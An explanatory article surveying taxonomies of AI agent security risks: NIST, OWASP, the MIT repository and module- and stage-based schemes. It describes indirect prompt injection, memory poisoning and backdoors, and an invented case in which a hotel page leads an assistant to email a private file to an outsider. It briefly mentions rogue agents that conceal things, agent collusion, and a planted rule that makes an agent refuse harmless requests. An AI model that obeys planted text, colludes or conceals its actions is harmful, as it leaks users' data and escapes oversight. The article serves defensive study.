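# Classifying the risks of AI agents by source and impact

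## AI agents, threats and the purpose of a taxonomy

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model repeatedly reads inputs, decides what to do next and acts through tools such as a web browser, a file store or an email account. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) observe in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that when a language model is used on its own, many of its failures go no further than the text it produces, unless a person or another program acts on that text. An agent acts on its own output, for example by sending it to someone, running it as code or saving it for later. Many things can therefore go wrong, and researchers, standards bodies and companies have drawn up taxonomies to classify them. A taxonomy is a set of categories with a rule for deciding what belongs in each.

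Early surveys sorted threats to agents by the part of the system or the step of its operation in which they occur. Gan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Risks*, objected that some threats span more than one part or step, and proposed sorting threats by source and impact. Judging that objection takes some knowledge of how agents work and what people want from a taxonomy.

### The agent loop

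For example, a user might ask an office assistant built as an agent to find a hotel near a conference in Lyon and put the booking deadline in the calendar.

The software around the model first assembles a prompt, the full text the model will read. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call and the user's request. If the assistant has a memory, the software also adds relevant notes from earlier conversations, such as this user's preference for walking to the venue. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a web search for hotels. The software, not the model, runs the search and appends the results to the prompt, and the model reads the whole prompt again. The cycle repeats, with further tool calls to open one hotel's page and create a calendar entry, until the model produces a message for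 the user.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the agent has read stays in the model's input until the software compresses the conversation to save space. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a command can do. It does not sandbox tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

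The result of each action becomes a new input, so text that a stranger wrote on the hotel's web page ends up in the same prompt as the user's request. This is much of the reason agents are hard to classify.

Memory stretches the loop across sessions, where a session is one task or conversation. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for attacks through agent memory, has a compact notation for this. Write $M_t$ for the contents of memory after session $t$, with $M_0$ empty. When a session ends, the memory software updates the store:

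$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed and did during session $t$, and $U$ stands for whatever extracting, merging or rewriting the software happens to do. Before each session the software retrieves some context for the new task $x_t$:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The hotel's page is part of $\tau_1$, so some of its text can pass into $M_1$ and then into the prompt of session 2, or of session 20 if nobody deletes it.

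The literature on AI agents often describes them in terms of modules and stages. A module is a functional part, such as the memory. Gan and colleagues count four: an input module, a decision module containing the language model, an output module, and a group of "external entities" that includes memory, tools, other agents and the environment. A stage is a step in the agent's operation, such as planning. The assistant is planning when the model determines that it must look up the booking deadline before entering it in the calendar. *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent's internal operation into perception, "brain" (reasoning and planning) and action, and adds its interactions with the environment, other agents and memory. The distinction between modules and stages is not always clear, since Gan and colleagues treat memory as a component and *AI Agents Under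 Threat* treats it as a kind of interaction.

### Threats, vulnerabilities, attacks and risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary collects definitions from official security publications, often a dozen or more for the same word. Most of its definitions of *threat* describe any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or individuals through an information system. For the office assistant, one threat is that text on a hotel's page steers it to a fraudulent booking site. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Here, the weakness is that the model receives its instructions and the text of a stranger's page in a single stream. An *attack* requires malicious activity, so it begins when somebody plants the text. *Risk* is a measure that typically depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. The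 same planted text poses a small risk if the assistant can only read pages and a much larger one if it can use the company credit card.

For AI agents, a threat is a way an attack or an internal defect could lead to harm. For example, an assistant might make up a booking deadline and enter it in the calendar, and the user could lose a room even though no one intended harm.

People use "threat" and "risk" more loosely than these definitions suggest. NIST's glossary gives "negative risk" as a synonym for threat, and one of its entries defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is close to the meaning of risk in the other entries. Writers on agents also mix the terms. Gan and colleagues, for example, use "risks" in their title but classify threats. This matters a little, because readers can't tell from a list of threats without likelihoods which to deal with first.

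Six kinds of threat come up repeatedly. In goal hijacking, an adversary redirects an agent from its intended task to another one. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent then follows them. A jailbreak is an input crafted to get a model past its developers' restrictions. Memory poisoning plants false or malicious content in an agent's stored notes or knowledge base, which the agent then uses in later tasks. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker builds in beforehand and that lies dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. In hallucination, a model presents false statements as fact, which can happen even when the input is harmless.

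Indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and goal hijacking describe an attack's route, location and result respectively, so a single attack can fit all three categories. Lists often still give them separate entries. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, has a list for agents in which goal hijacking is item 1 and memory poisoning is item 6, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. A category's definition can also vary within a single document. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, but the main text lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect prompt injection, which a third party carries out.

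### What people use a taxonomy for

A taxonomy can reveal gaps in research. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security, used them to build a taxonomy, and then classified 22 attack studies and 11 benchmarks with it. The evidence was concentrated on attacks on prompts and reasoning, attacks on memory, and attacks through tools, mostly against single agents. Threats that persist over long periods, or that spread through groups of agents or the people working with them, had less coverage. These gaps may reflect how the studies were selected rather than the state of the field, because Baek and colleagues included only attack studies that had released code, data or similar material, and ten of the 11 benchmarks are tied to studies already in the set.

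Defenders want a taxonomy that links each named problem to measures they can try. Vassilev and colleagues list mitigations for each class of attack. For indirect prompt injection, these include training models to rank sources of instructions by trust, filtering instructions out of third-party data, and marking untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. They also discuss designing systems on the more pessimistic assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output, and limiting what that output can do. Each class has an identifier in an index. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the index's expected uses included precise references to attacks and mitigations, products that check compliance, and university courses.

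Testers need to break a risk category into steps they can test. Memory poisoning, for example, requires malicious content to get into memory, survive there and affect something later, and a system may block one of these steps but not another. *MemSecBench* (2026) turns the category into 310 test cases. Each follows malicious content from when an agent writes it to memory, through its later consequences, to an attempt to remove it, with seven checkpoints along the way. To compare memory systems, the researchers rerun the same case with the same model, agent software and environment, and change only the memory system. *MemoryDojo* controls the attacker's powers just as strictly. The attacker may tamper with one tool result, once, and may not touch the user's requests or the memory software.

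Counting incidents also requires an agreed unit. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Companies had put instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages, so that a click could leave the assistant with a standing preference for the company's products. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* identified this behaviour as AML.T0080, Memory Poisoning, in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. A shared code lets two organisations establish that they have seen the same technique, but not how many times it happened. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has an entry on the finding, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which mentions more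 than 50 companies in 14 industries. This could be counted as one incident or fifty, so somebody has to choose the unit before the totals can be interpreted.

How good a taxonomy is depends partly on who will use it, and people with these different jobs will want different categories. Someone counting incidents wants each event in exactly one category, since double counting inflates the totals. Listing a threat in three categories causes no problem for someone choosing defences, who may well prefer it. NIST's index does this with indirect prompt injection, which it lists under availability violations, integrity violations and privacy compromises.

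### The poisoned-page case

An invented case shows how much can depend on that choice. The user asks the office assistant to summarize a web page about hotels in Lyon, where someone has hidden instructions. The assistant returns a decent summary, but it also saves a note to memory that falsely records that the user wants a certain outside contact to receive copies of project files. The user notices nothing odd. A week later, in a new conversation, the user asks the assistant to tell the team that the budget is finished. The assistant retrieves the note, writes to the team, and also emails the private budget file to the outside contact.

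| Session | Event | Module | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary of a web page | Input handling | Perceiving |
| 1 | The assistant opens the page | Tools | Acting |
| 1 | The page's text, hidden instructions included, joins the prompt | Input handling | Perceiving |
| 1 | The model treats the hidden text as an instruction and opts to save a note | Model | Planning |
| 1 | The assistant stores the false note | Memory | Acting |
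| 1 | The user receives an ordinary summary | Output | Acting |
| 2, a week later | The user makes an unrelated request | Input handling | Perceiving |
| 2 | The assistant retrieves the note | Memory | Perceiving |
| 2 | The model plans an extra email with the file attached | Model | Planning |
| 2 | The assistant sends the private file to the outsider | Tools | Acting |
| 2 | The user reads that the task is done | Output | Acting |

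That makes five modules, three stages (each more than once) and two sessions. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, Deng and colleagues would put retrieving a note under interaction with memory, though it looks like perceiving.

The case is invented but plausible. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks like it, in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a fabricated memory about its user. Assistants stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These figures cover only storage. The assistant must still retrieve the memory later and act on it, and the researchers measured those steps separately. Microsoft's cases show that people attempt similar attacks outside the laboratory, but in those cases the instructions arrived through a link that filled in the user's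 own prompt, and the aim was advertising, not theft.

The poisoned-page case fits several categories. It could be classified under input handling, because the attack arrived with the page and a filter there might have stopped it. Anyone who thinks models should distinguish a user's wishes from a stranger's text will classify it under the model, because the page did no harm until the model followed it. Many security specialists would probably call it memory poisoning. Reviewing what goes into memory is a sensible response to that risk, but a false note leaks nothing unless an agent acts on it. The leak itself happened in the email tool, where asking the user to confirm could have prevented it.

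An investigator would probably start from the leaked file and open the log of the second session. The log contains a routine request, a note that looks like the user's own preference, and an email to the wrong person. On that evidence, the investigator would naturally label the incident an unauthorised tool call, which leaves out the web page.

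## How risk taxonomies are built

A colleague who read the log of the first session instead would probably classify the same incident as memory poisoning. Whether that disagreement is a fault in the categories depends on the requirements they are meant to meet. Computer security researchers had set such requirements, and tried most of the obvious ways to arrange categories, long before anyone built agents on language models.

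### Six criteria and a stricter definition

In the 1990s, organisations that kept records of attacks on computers had trouble combining them, because each used its own terms. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, set out to supply shared ones, drawing on incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. They held that satisfactory categories have six characteristics, a list they credit to a 1994 book by Amoroso:

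- **Mutually exclusive:** an item that belongs in one category belongs in no other.
- **Exhaustive:** together, the categories cover every possibility.
- **Unambiguous:** the definitions are precise enough that nobody is unsure where an item goes.
- **Repeatable:** classifying the same item again gives the same answer, whoever does it.
- **Accepted:** the categories are logical and intuitive enough that people could come to adopt them generally.
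- **Useful:** sorting items this way gives some insight into the field.

Some of these criteria are much easier to check than others. A designer can look for overlaps and gaps on paper, but testing whether a scheme is repeatable requires several people to classify the same items separately. Clear definitions don't guarantee agreement, since two investigators who share a glossary can still disagree if they have read different logs. Anyone can make a scheme exhaustive by adding a category named "other", but readers learn almost nothing about the items in it.

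Howard and Longstaff did not expect any taxonomy to meet all six criteria. They wrote that a taxonomy approximates reality, so even a satisfactory one will fall short somewhere, particularly when the data are as imprecise as computer security records tend to be. They did not say which criterion to give up first, and the choice presumably depends on what the taxonomy is for.

Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, had been less forgiving. For them a taxonomy is a series of decision procedures that assigns each item exactly one tuple, meaning one ordered list of answers. With procedures $f_1, \dots, f_n$, an item $x$ receives the label

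$$x \mapsto (f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots, f_n(x))$$

and every $f_i$ has to return one answer, never two and never none. Their model is biology, where each species has one kingdom, one phylum and so on down to one genus. (Six ranks ending in genus don't quite single out a species, since lions and tigers share all six, but the idea is clear enough.) They wanted unique labels for practical reasons. An analyst could then recognise a vulnerability as new, and could count the known members of a class before deciding where to spend effort. They went on to show that two security flaws, one of them in the terminal program xterm, each fit in more than one place under all three of the schemes they examined.

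A scheme with overlapping categories is a defective taxonomy under Howard and Longstaff's standard and not a taxonomy at all under Bishop and Bailey's, which few of the schemes that people now use for AI risk would meet. Asking a better question sometimes fixes the overlap. In the poisoned-page case, "In which module did the attack happen?" has five answers, while "Through which module did the harmful text first arrive?" has one or nearly one. The procedure would still need a rule for whether the text arrived when the browsing tool fetched the page or later, when input handling added the text to the prompt.

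### Lists and grids in computer security

Howard and Longstaff judged earlier schemes against the six criteria, starting with the simplest, a list of defined terms. Their example has 24 terms, including wiretapping, dumpster diving, viruses and logic bombs (hidden code that does damage when some condition is met). The terms overlap, because a virus can carry a logic bomb. Even terms that did not overlap would not help much, because attackers combine methods and a single attack would still fall under several terms. A complete list would also be too long to use and would not show how its entries are related. And people did not agree on the definitions, even for a term as common as "computer virus".

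Grouping methods under a few headings adds some structure. Cheswick and Bellovin did this in a 1994 textbook on firewalls, with seven categories that include stealing passwords, social engineering and denial of service. Howard and Longstaff thought this was one of the more thoughtful lists but found most of the same problems in it. For example, an attacker who talks an employee into revealing a password fits under both stealing passwords and social engineering.

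Another approach sorts attacks by result rather than method. One version has three categories: corruption (someone changes information without authority), leakage (information ends up where it should not be) and denial (a service becomes unavailable). Howard and Longstaff conceded that many attacks fit exactly one of these, except when intruders only want more access or use a computer's resources without degrading the service for anyone else. They objected mainly that so few categories convey little information. "Leakage" is a correct label for the poisoned-page case, but it doesn't show that a web page or a memory store was involved. The label is also incomplete, because the false note corrupted the assistant's memory a week before any file leaked.

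Empirical lists group recorded incidents. Neumann and Parker published one in 1989 with eight categories, ranging from external information theft, such as glancing at someone's terminal, to using one system to create a malicious program for another. Howard and Longstaff rated this form fairly highly because a carefully built list could be exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous and repeatable. They doubted that it would win acceptance, because eight categories with no visible logic are hard to remember and show no relationships. Amoroso had made the same complaint, but admitted that the suitability of a list based on actual occurrences is hard to dispute. Howard and Longstaff may have overestimated how exhaustive such a list can be, since it covers only what has happened so far, which is a weaker guarantee of completeness when the technology is new.

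A grid classifies risks along two axes at once. Perry and Wallich's 1984 grid has 36 cells. One axis lists potential perpetrators: operators, programmers, data entry clerks, internal users, outside users, and intruders. The other lists potential effects: physical destruction, information destruction, data diddling (tampering with data), theft of services, browsing, and theft of information. Howard and Longstaff judged the categories on each axis to be mutually exclusive and perhaps exhaustive. They found the terms inside the grid neither logical nor intuitive, but they liked how it connected perpetrators to results.

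The idea of classifying threats by both where they come from and what they lead to was therefore forty years old when Gan and colleagues proposed sorting threats to agents by source and impact, although "source" can mean things other than a perpetrator. In the poisoned-page case, the effect fits the old grid well, as theft of information. The perpetrator is harder to place, because whoever wrote the hotel page never used or broke into the user's computer, and the assistant that sent the file is not among the six options.

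Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), working at the US Naval Research Laboratory, collected 50 security flaws that others had already described in print. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* classifies them on three axes: how, when and where each flaw got into its system.

| Axis | Question | Where the 50 flaws fell |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | How did the flaw enter the system? | 32 by accident, 18 on purpose (8 of those without malice) |
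| Time of introduction | When did it enter? | 38 during development, 3 during maintenance, 9 during operation |
| Location | Where in the system does it appear? | 35 in the operating system, 11 in support software, 1 in an application, 3 in hardware |

A flaw can be deliberate without being malicious, as when a programmer adds a remote debugging feature that also opens a way in. Landwehr and colleagues sorted 50 flaws by origin, timing and place, but warned against reading the counts as statistics about computers in general, since the cases were not a random sample. They were interested in how someone with better data could use these categories. If most flaws turned out to be accidental, code review and testing would be a good investment. If most serious flaws were malicious, it might make more sense to hire more trustworthy programmers and to test by attempting break-ins. They remarked that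 a taxonomy "embodies a theory" of the things it sorts, and theirs reflects the theory that defenders can act on a flaw's origin, timing and place.

They also admitted that exclusive and exhaustive categories were often not feasible at the finer levels. On the genesis axis, two flaws have a secondary label.

Howard and Longstaff strongly criticized Landwehr and colleagues' scheme. They objected that it used terms such as "Trojan horse" that had no accepted definition, that its several "other" categories made it doubtful the scheme was exhaustive, and that an actual attack could fall into several categories at once. They concluded that the scheme, though complicated, was mostly a sophisticated list. The objection about attacks seems a little unfair, because Landwehr and colleagues were classifying flaws, and one attack may exploit several flaws that each have a clear label. Howard and Longstaff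 anticipated this reply and answered that the attack as a whole would still fall into multiple categories, a problem they called difficult, if not impossible, to eliminate. They proposed describing an attack as a sequence of steps, with a separate set of categories for each step.

### Categories from theory and from existing documents

One way to build a taxonomy of AI risks is to reason out the categories before looking at cases. Howard and Longstaff mostly did this, then used CERT's incidents to refine the result. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a much-cited example for AI, Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI. It classifies systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was a deliberate human act, a human mistake, the environment or the system itself, which gives eight pathways.

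The eight cells follow from the questions alone, so the scheme needs no corpus and can classify events that nobody has seen yet. However, the cells are very broad. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, which belongs under "after deployment, on purpose". The poisoned-page case belongs there too, although the two have almost nothing else in common.

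Slattery and colleagues drew on Yampolskiy's scheme to build the MIT AI Risk Repository, a much larger database of risks taken from existing taxonomies. Their searches and consultations produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using machine-learning software to help judge when further screening would find little, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts' recommendations added 31 more by December 2025. The team extracted 1,725 risk categories and subcategories from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording as far as possible.

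To sort them, the team used a method known as best-fit framework synthesis. The researchers pick the existing scheme that suits their purpose best, classify a sample of items with it, see what doesn't fit, change the categories and try again. Starting from Yampolskiy, they went through three rounds and arrived at a causal taxonomy with three questions:

- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
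- **Intent:** was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** did the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has "other" as an answer. A second taxonomy, of hazards and harms, started from six areas of language-model risk that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. The risks that most often didn't fit these areas concerned system failures, security vulnerabilities, and competition or weak governance among AI developers. The revised version has seven domains, such as misinformation and "privacy and security", with 24 subdomains.

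Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) had hoped to use a single scheme for *The AI Risk Repository*, but it did not work. Some of the 74 documents sorted risks by cause and others by the resulting harm, and categories of one kind could not absorb categories of the other. In an earlier edition, the team wrote that "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" and "noisy training data" do not belong in the same list. Keeping the causal and domain taxonomies apart is close in spirit to separating source from impact, and the team arrived at this division by trying to merge dozens of schemes that mostly had nothing to do with agents.

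The two taxonomies deal with overlap differently. In the causal one, a risk that fits two answers goes under "other". This keeps the categories exclusive, but 21% of the coded risks have "other" as their entity and 25% have it as their timing. The domains may overlap in principle, but the coders put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain. In the poisoned-page case, intent and timing are easy to code. Entity is harder because a person hid the instructions and the assistant acted on them, so "other" is probably right. The domain could be a compromise of privacy or an attack on a security vulnerability, and a coder would have to choose one.

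A single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, so it is unknown whether two coders would choose the same categories. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether outsiders can apply the categories reliably. About 13% of the risks were not classified under either taxonomy, mostly because the original descriptions gave too little detail or did not describe a risk.

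A corpus of taxonomies also reflects what their writers chose to write about. The database attributes 42% of coded risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, but these shares don't measure which causes more harm, and the team did not collect likelihoods or severities. On average the documents cover 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Only 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, which matters for anyone using the repository for agents. Slattery and colleagues released the first version in August 2024, with 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. The repository is still growing, and the team reviews suggestions twice a year.

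A taxonomy's categories depend on the documents it is built from. The AIR 2024 taxonomy drew 314 risk types from regulations and company policies, so it covers what lawmakers and companies have thought to restrict. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) mentions AIR 2024 alongside IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which arranges risks by lifecycle stage, and a Chinese government framework that arranges them by source.

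### Categories from experts, incidents and audits

People who run agents may know about a problem before any paper or regulation covers it. OWASP's list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, relies on these people. OWASP (2025) reported that the work took more than a year, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. A review board with members from bodies including NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated it. The list came out in December 2025 as the 2026 edition. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who helped lead the project, tie most of the ten categories to things that had already gone wrong, and name an incident for six (*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, 2025).

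| Category | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden prompts turn an assistant into a means of leaking data | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
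| 5. Unexpected code execution | Instructions in ordinary language lead to the running of harmful code | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted content changes behaviour long after the first interaction | Gemini memory attack |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | False signals spread through automated systems and do more damage as they go | None |
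| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Polished explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | None |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent is misaligned, conceals things or acts on its own account | Replit "meltdown" |

The OWASP list is what Howard and Longstaff call a list of categories. As usual with such lists, the categories overlap. The poisoned-page case, for example, fits at least categories 1, 2 and 6. The list has ten entries because it follows the format of OWASP's other lists, and it is meant to cover only the most critical risks.

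This need not concern a company that wants to know what to worry about first, but the method makes the result hard to check. The two announcements describe the contributors at length, and one mentions thousands of comments, but neither gives a rule for deriving the ten categories from the comments. Another group of a hundred experts might well have produced a different set of ten.

OWASP's companion list, which covers language model applications in general, makes more use of incidents. For the August 2026 edition, according to Cyber Security News, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The ranking combined the incident data with a vote among practitioners, which carried roughly 75% of the weight.

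Practitioners voted prompt injection first, as they had in the two previous editions, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Misinformation was one of the most frequent threats by incident count but came seventh in the final ranking. Votes and incident counts gave similar results for the disclosure of sensitive information, which came second.

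According to OWASP, security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, but a small threat would also produce few records, so the count isn't enough to confirm it. The way people file incidents may also lower the count. If investigators label what they can see, as in the poisoned-page case, they will record some prompt injections as disclosures.

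The incidents also seem to have been used more to rank the categories than to create them, since at least five of the ten, including prompt injection and misinformation, were already on the previous list. Neumann and Parker's eight categories are a purer example of generalising from cases. The new edition helpfully expands the mappings to other schemes, including OWASP's own agentic list and MITRE ATLAS (OWASP, 2026), so someone who has filed an incident under one scheme can look for its counterpart in another.

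Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, built their taxonomy from what had proved workable in more than ten years of evaluations. It has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories, and agents have their own category. They criticize nearly all other taxonomies for only naming risks, which leaves auditors to work out what to test and how bad a given result is.

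One taxonomy separates each risk from the mechanisms through which it appears. For example, a model can leak personal data because someone put the data in its prompt or because it memorised the data in training. The worst severity score begins at a 60% leak rate for data in the prompt but at 30% for memorised data, on the reasoning that users don't know the memorised data is exposed. A demonstration applied these thresholds to published results for an early version of GPT-4, which disclosed email addresses from its prompt in 0% of trials by default, 51% after seeing one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% after seeing three. The model received the lowest grade, E, because the taxonomy uses the worst score rather than the average.

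This comes closer than the other schemes to meeting the sixth criterion, usefulness, at least for auditors. It helps less with repeatability, because Eticas has published thresholds only for this example in the taxonomy. Another auditor could adopt all of its published categories and still be unable to reproduce its grades.

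## Classifying threats by module and by stage

An engineer who has to repair an agent first needs to know which part to look at. The most direct way to show this is to sort threats by location, as two surveys from 2024 do. One sorts them by system part. The other's categories are harder to describe, although Gan and colleagues called them stages when they criticized both surveys.

### Four modules

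In *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) classify the risks of all kinds of language model systems, including chatbots that never call a tool, so agents are only part of their subject. They observe that most earlier taxonomies assessed what was wrong with the text a model produces. To show which part of the system a problem belongs to, they divide 12 risks, with 44 narrower topics, among four modules.

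| Module | What it contains | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The receiver for users' requests, with filters that screen or limit them | Requests on unsafe topics; adversarial prompts (prompt injection and jailbreaks) |
| Language model | The model and its training data | Privacy leakage; toxicity and bias; hallucination; attacks on the model, such as copying it through repeated queries |
| Toolchain | Software development tools, hardware platforms and external tools | Security flaws in each of these |
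| Output | The part that returns answers, with safeguards that check or revise them | Harmful content; untruthful content; misuse, such as plagiarism |

The toolchain is the most varied of the four modules. It includes the Python interpreter and the graphics processors that developers use to train a model, as well as the web search that the finished system calls while answering a question. Cui and colleagues thought earlier surveys had neglected this area. Their example was a flaw in an open-source library, the Redis client, that caused ChatGPT to leak users' chat histories and that better training of the model would not have prevented.

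The scheme is meant to help an engineer start from a risk, find the modules that need attention and choose defences for them. Cui and colleagues give the example of a privacy leak, which they trace to the input, the language model and the toolchain. The developers should therefore harden the system against adversarial prompts, train the model with privacy-preserving methods and repair the vulnerable tools. A single risk can thus fall under several modules. Bishop and Bailey's definition of a taxonomy would rule this out, but it suits an engineer who needs to know what to repair.

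Cui and colleagues also list leaked personal information under output, as a form of harmful content. They list false statements there too, as untruthful content, and refer the reader back to hallucination, under the language model, for the causes.

The survey's 12 defence strategies, which cover 35 techniques, follow the same four modules. The language model has one strategy for each of its four risks. Strategies and risks match less closely in the output module, where the strategies are to detect bad content, to block or correct it, and to watermark generated text so that people can recognise it as machine-made. Detection, for instance, helps with both harmful and untruthful content.

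### Four knowledge gaps

In a review specifically about agents, Deng and colleagues organised more than 100 papers, mostly from January 2022 to April 2024, around four "knowledge gaps", which they describe as the origin of agents' security problems.

| Knowledge gap | Location of the threats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Users' inputs over several steps are unpredictable | Perception | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks |
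| Internal execution is complex and hard to observe | Brain | Backdoors, misalignment, hallucination, flawed plans |
| (the same gap) | Action | Risky tool calls, vulnerable or compromised tools |
| Operating environments vary | Environment | Exhausted computing resources, interference with sensors |
| Outside entities may not deserve trust | Other agents | Secret collusion, errors that spread from agent to agent |
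| (the same gap) | Memory | Poisoned entries, extraction of private data |

This scheme treats perception, brain and action as internal to the agent and everything else as external interaction. Deng and colleagues classify memory as external because, in their view, most security risks involving memory come from retrieving external resources. The classification is based more on where threats originate than on how the software is built, since even a memory store on the user's own computer counts as external.

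The scheme can separate incidents that have similar results but different causes. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks an agent to share confidential engineering notes with a colleague but forgets to give the colleague's address. The agent makes up an address from the colleague's name and grants access to it. Deng and colleagues classify this as hallucination, under the brain. As in the poisoned-page case, a private file goes to the wrong person, but this time no one planted anything to cause it.

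The survey's overview table describes each paper in several columns, of which three concern the threat itself:

- **Risk source** is a location in the agent's workflow, one of the six in the table above.
- **Threat model** is the attacker or the vulnerable entity. Values include "malicious user" and "malicious data provider", but also "LLM deployment", for failures that need no attacker.
- **Target effects** are the possible outcomes, such as data leakage, manipulated output or degraded performance.

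In the table, "source" means a place in the agent, and the next column gives the person responsible. For a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues on indirect prompt injection, the table lists perception as the source, a malicious data provider as the attacker, and data theft among the effects. The remaining columns record whether a paper offers prevention or detection, and how strong the defence is.

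More than two dozen rows fall under perception, but only four under action and five under memory. This imbalance probably reflects what researchers had studied by early 2024 more than where agents are weakest. Row counts can also overstate the number of papers, since a single paper, on a self-replicating prompt called Morris II, has rows under perception, other agents and memory.

### Parts and steps

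A module is a part of the software, while a stage is a step in its operation. Gan and colleagues drew this distinction when describing the two earlier surveys, and they restated the four knowledge gaps as four stages: perception, internal execution, action in the environment, and interaction with untrusted external entities.

This is a fairly free reading, since "variability of operational environments" is a difficulty and needs some rewording to become a step that an agent performs. But Deng and colleagues' wording partly supports it. They say the risk source column covers attacks at "various stages" of an agent's workflow, and they call perception a step, though elsewhere they call perception, brain and action components. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses yet another label for the scheme, "Lifecycle and Multi Agent Threats".

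Sometimes it makes no difference whether engineers classify a threat by module or by stage. When a user types a jailbreak, the input module receives it during the perceiving stage, so a filter for typed requests would go in the same place either way.

For memory threats, the stage matters as well as the module. Deng and colleagues describe three phases in an agent's use of memory: it stores information it has gathered, processes it into a more usable form, and later draws on it to decide what to do. In the poisoned-page case, the assistant writes the false note to memory in the first session and reads it back a week later. From the label "memory", an engineer can tell which component to inspect, but not whether to check notes when the assistant saves them, when it retrieves them, or both.

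Xinhao Deng, Ke Xu and Qi Li, who co-wrote Cui's four-module survey, have since classified threats by stage. (The Deng who led the survey of knowledge gaps is Zehang Deng.) In March 2026 the three and others published *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to its user's files and tools. The paper sorts threats into five stages: initialization, input, inference, decision and execution. It puts memory poisoning under inference and demonstrates it with a made-up rule that an attacker plants in OpenClaw's memory. In later sessions the agent cites the rule and refuses harmless requests.

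A month later, *AgentWard* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a proposed security design for agents, used nearly the same five stages but replaced inference with memory, which is a part of an agent rather than a step in its operation. The choice is understandable, since people want to protect the memory store as a whole, but it shows how hard it is to keep parts and steps separate, even when the same researchers draw up both lists.

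The most useful addition is initialization, when an agent loads its settings, plugins and "skills" (packages of instructions and code that extend what it can do), before the user has asked for anything. *Taming OpenClaw* cites an audit in which about 26% of community-contributed tools had security vulnerabilities. In Cui's scheme, a malicious plugin and a misleading search result are both toolchain problems. Classifying by stage separates them, which matters because a company can vet plugins in advance but can't vet every page that a search might return. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classifies threats by both module and stage, using a grid of five modules by five lifecycle stages.

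### Matching defences and responsibilities to locations

Gan and colleagues argued that both earlier schemes misplace threats that cross modules or stages, but conceded that the schemes "clearly highlight the sources of attacks". People who defend agents have good reasons to care about where attacks originate.

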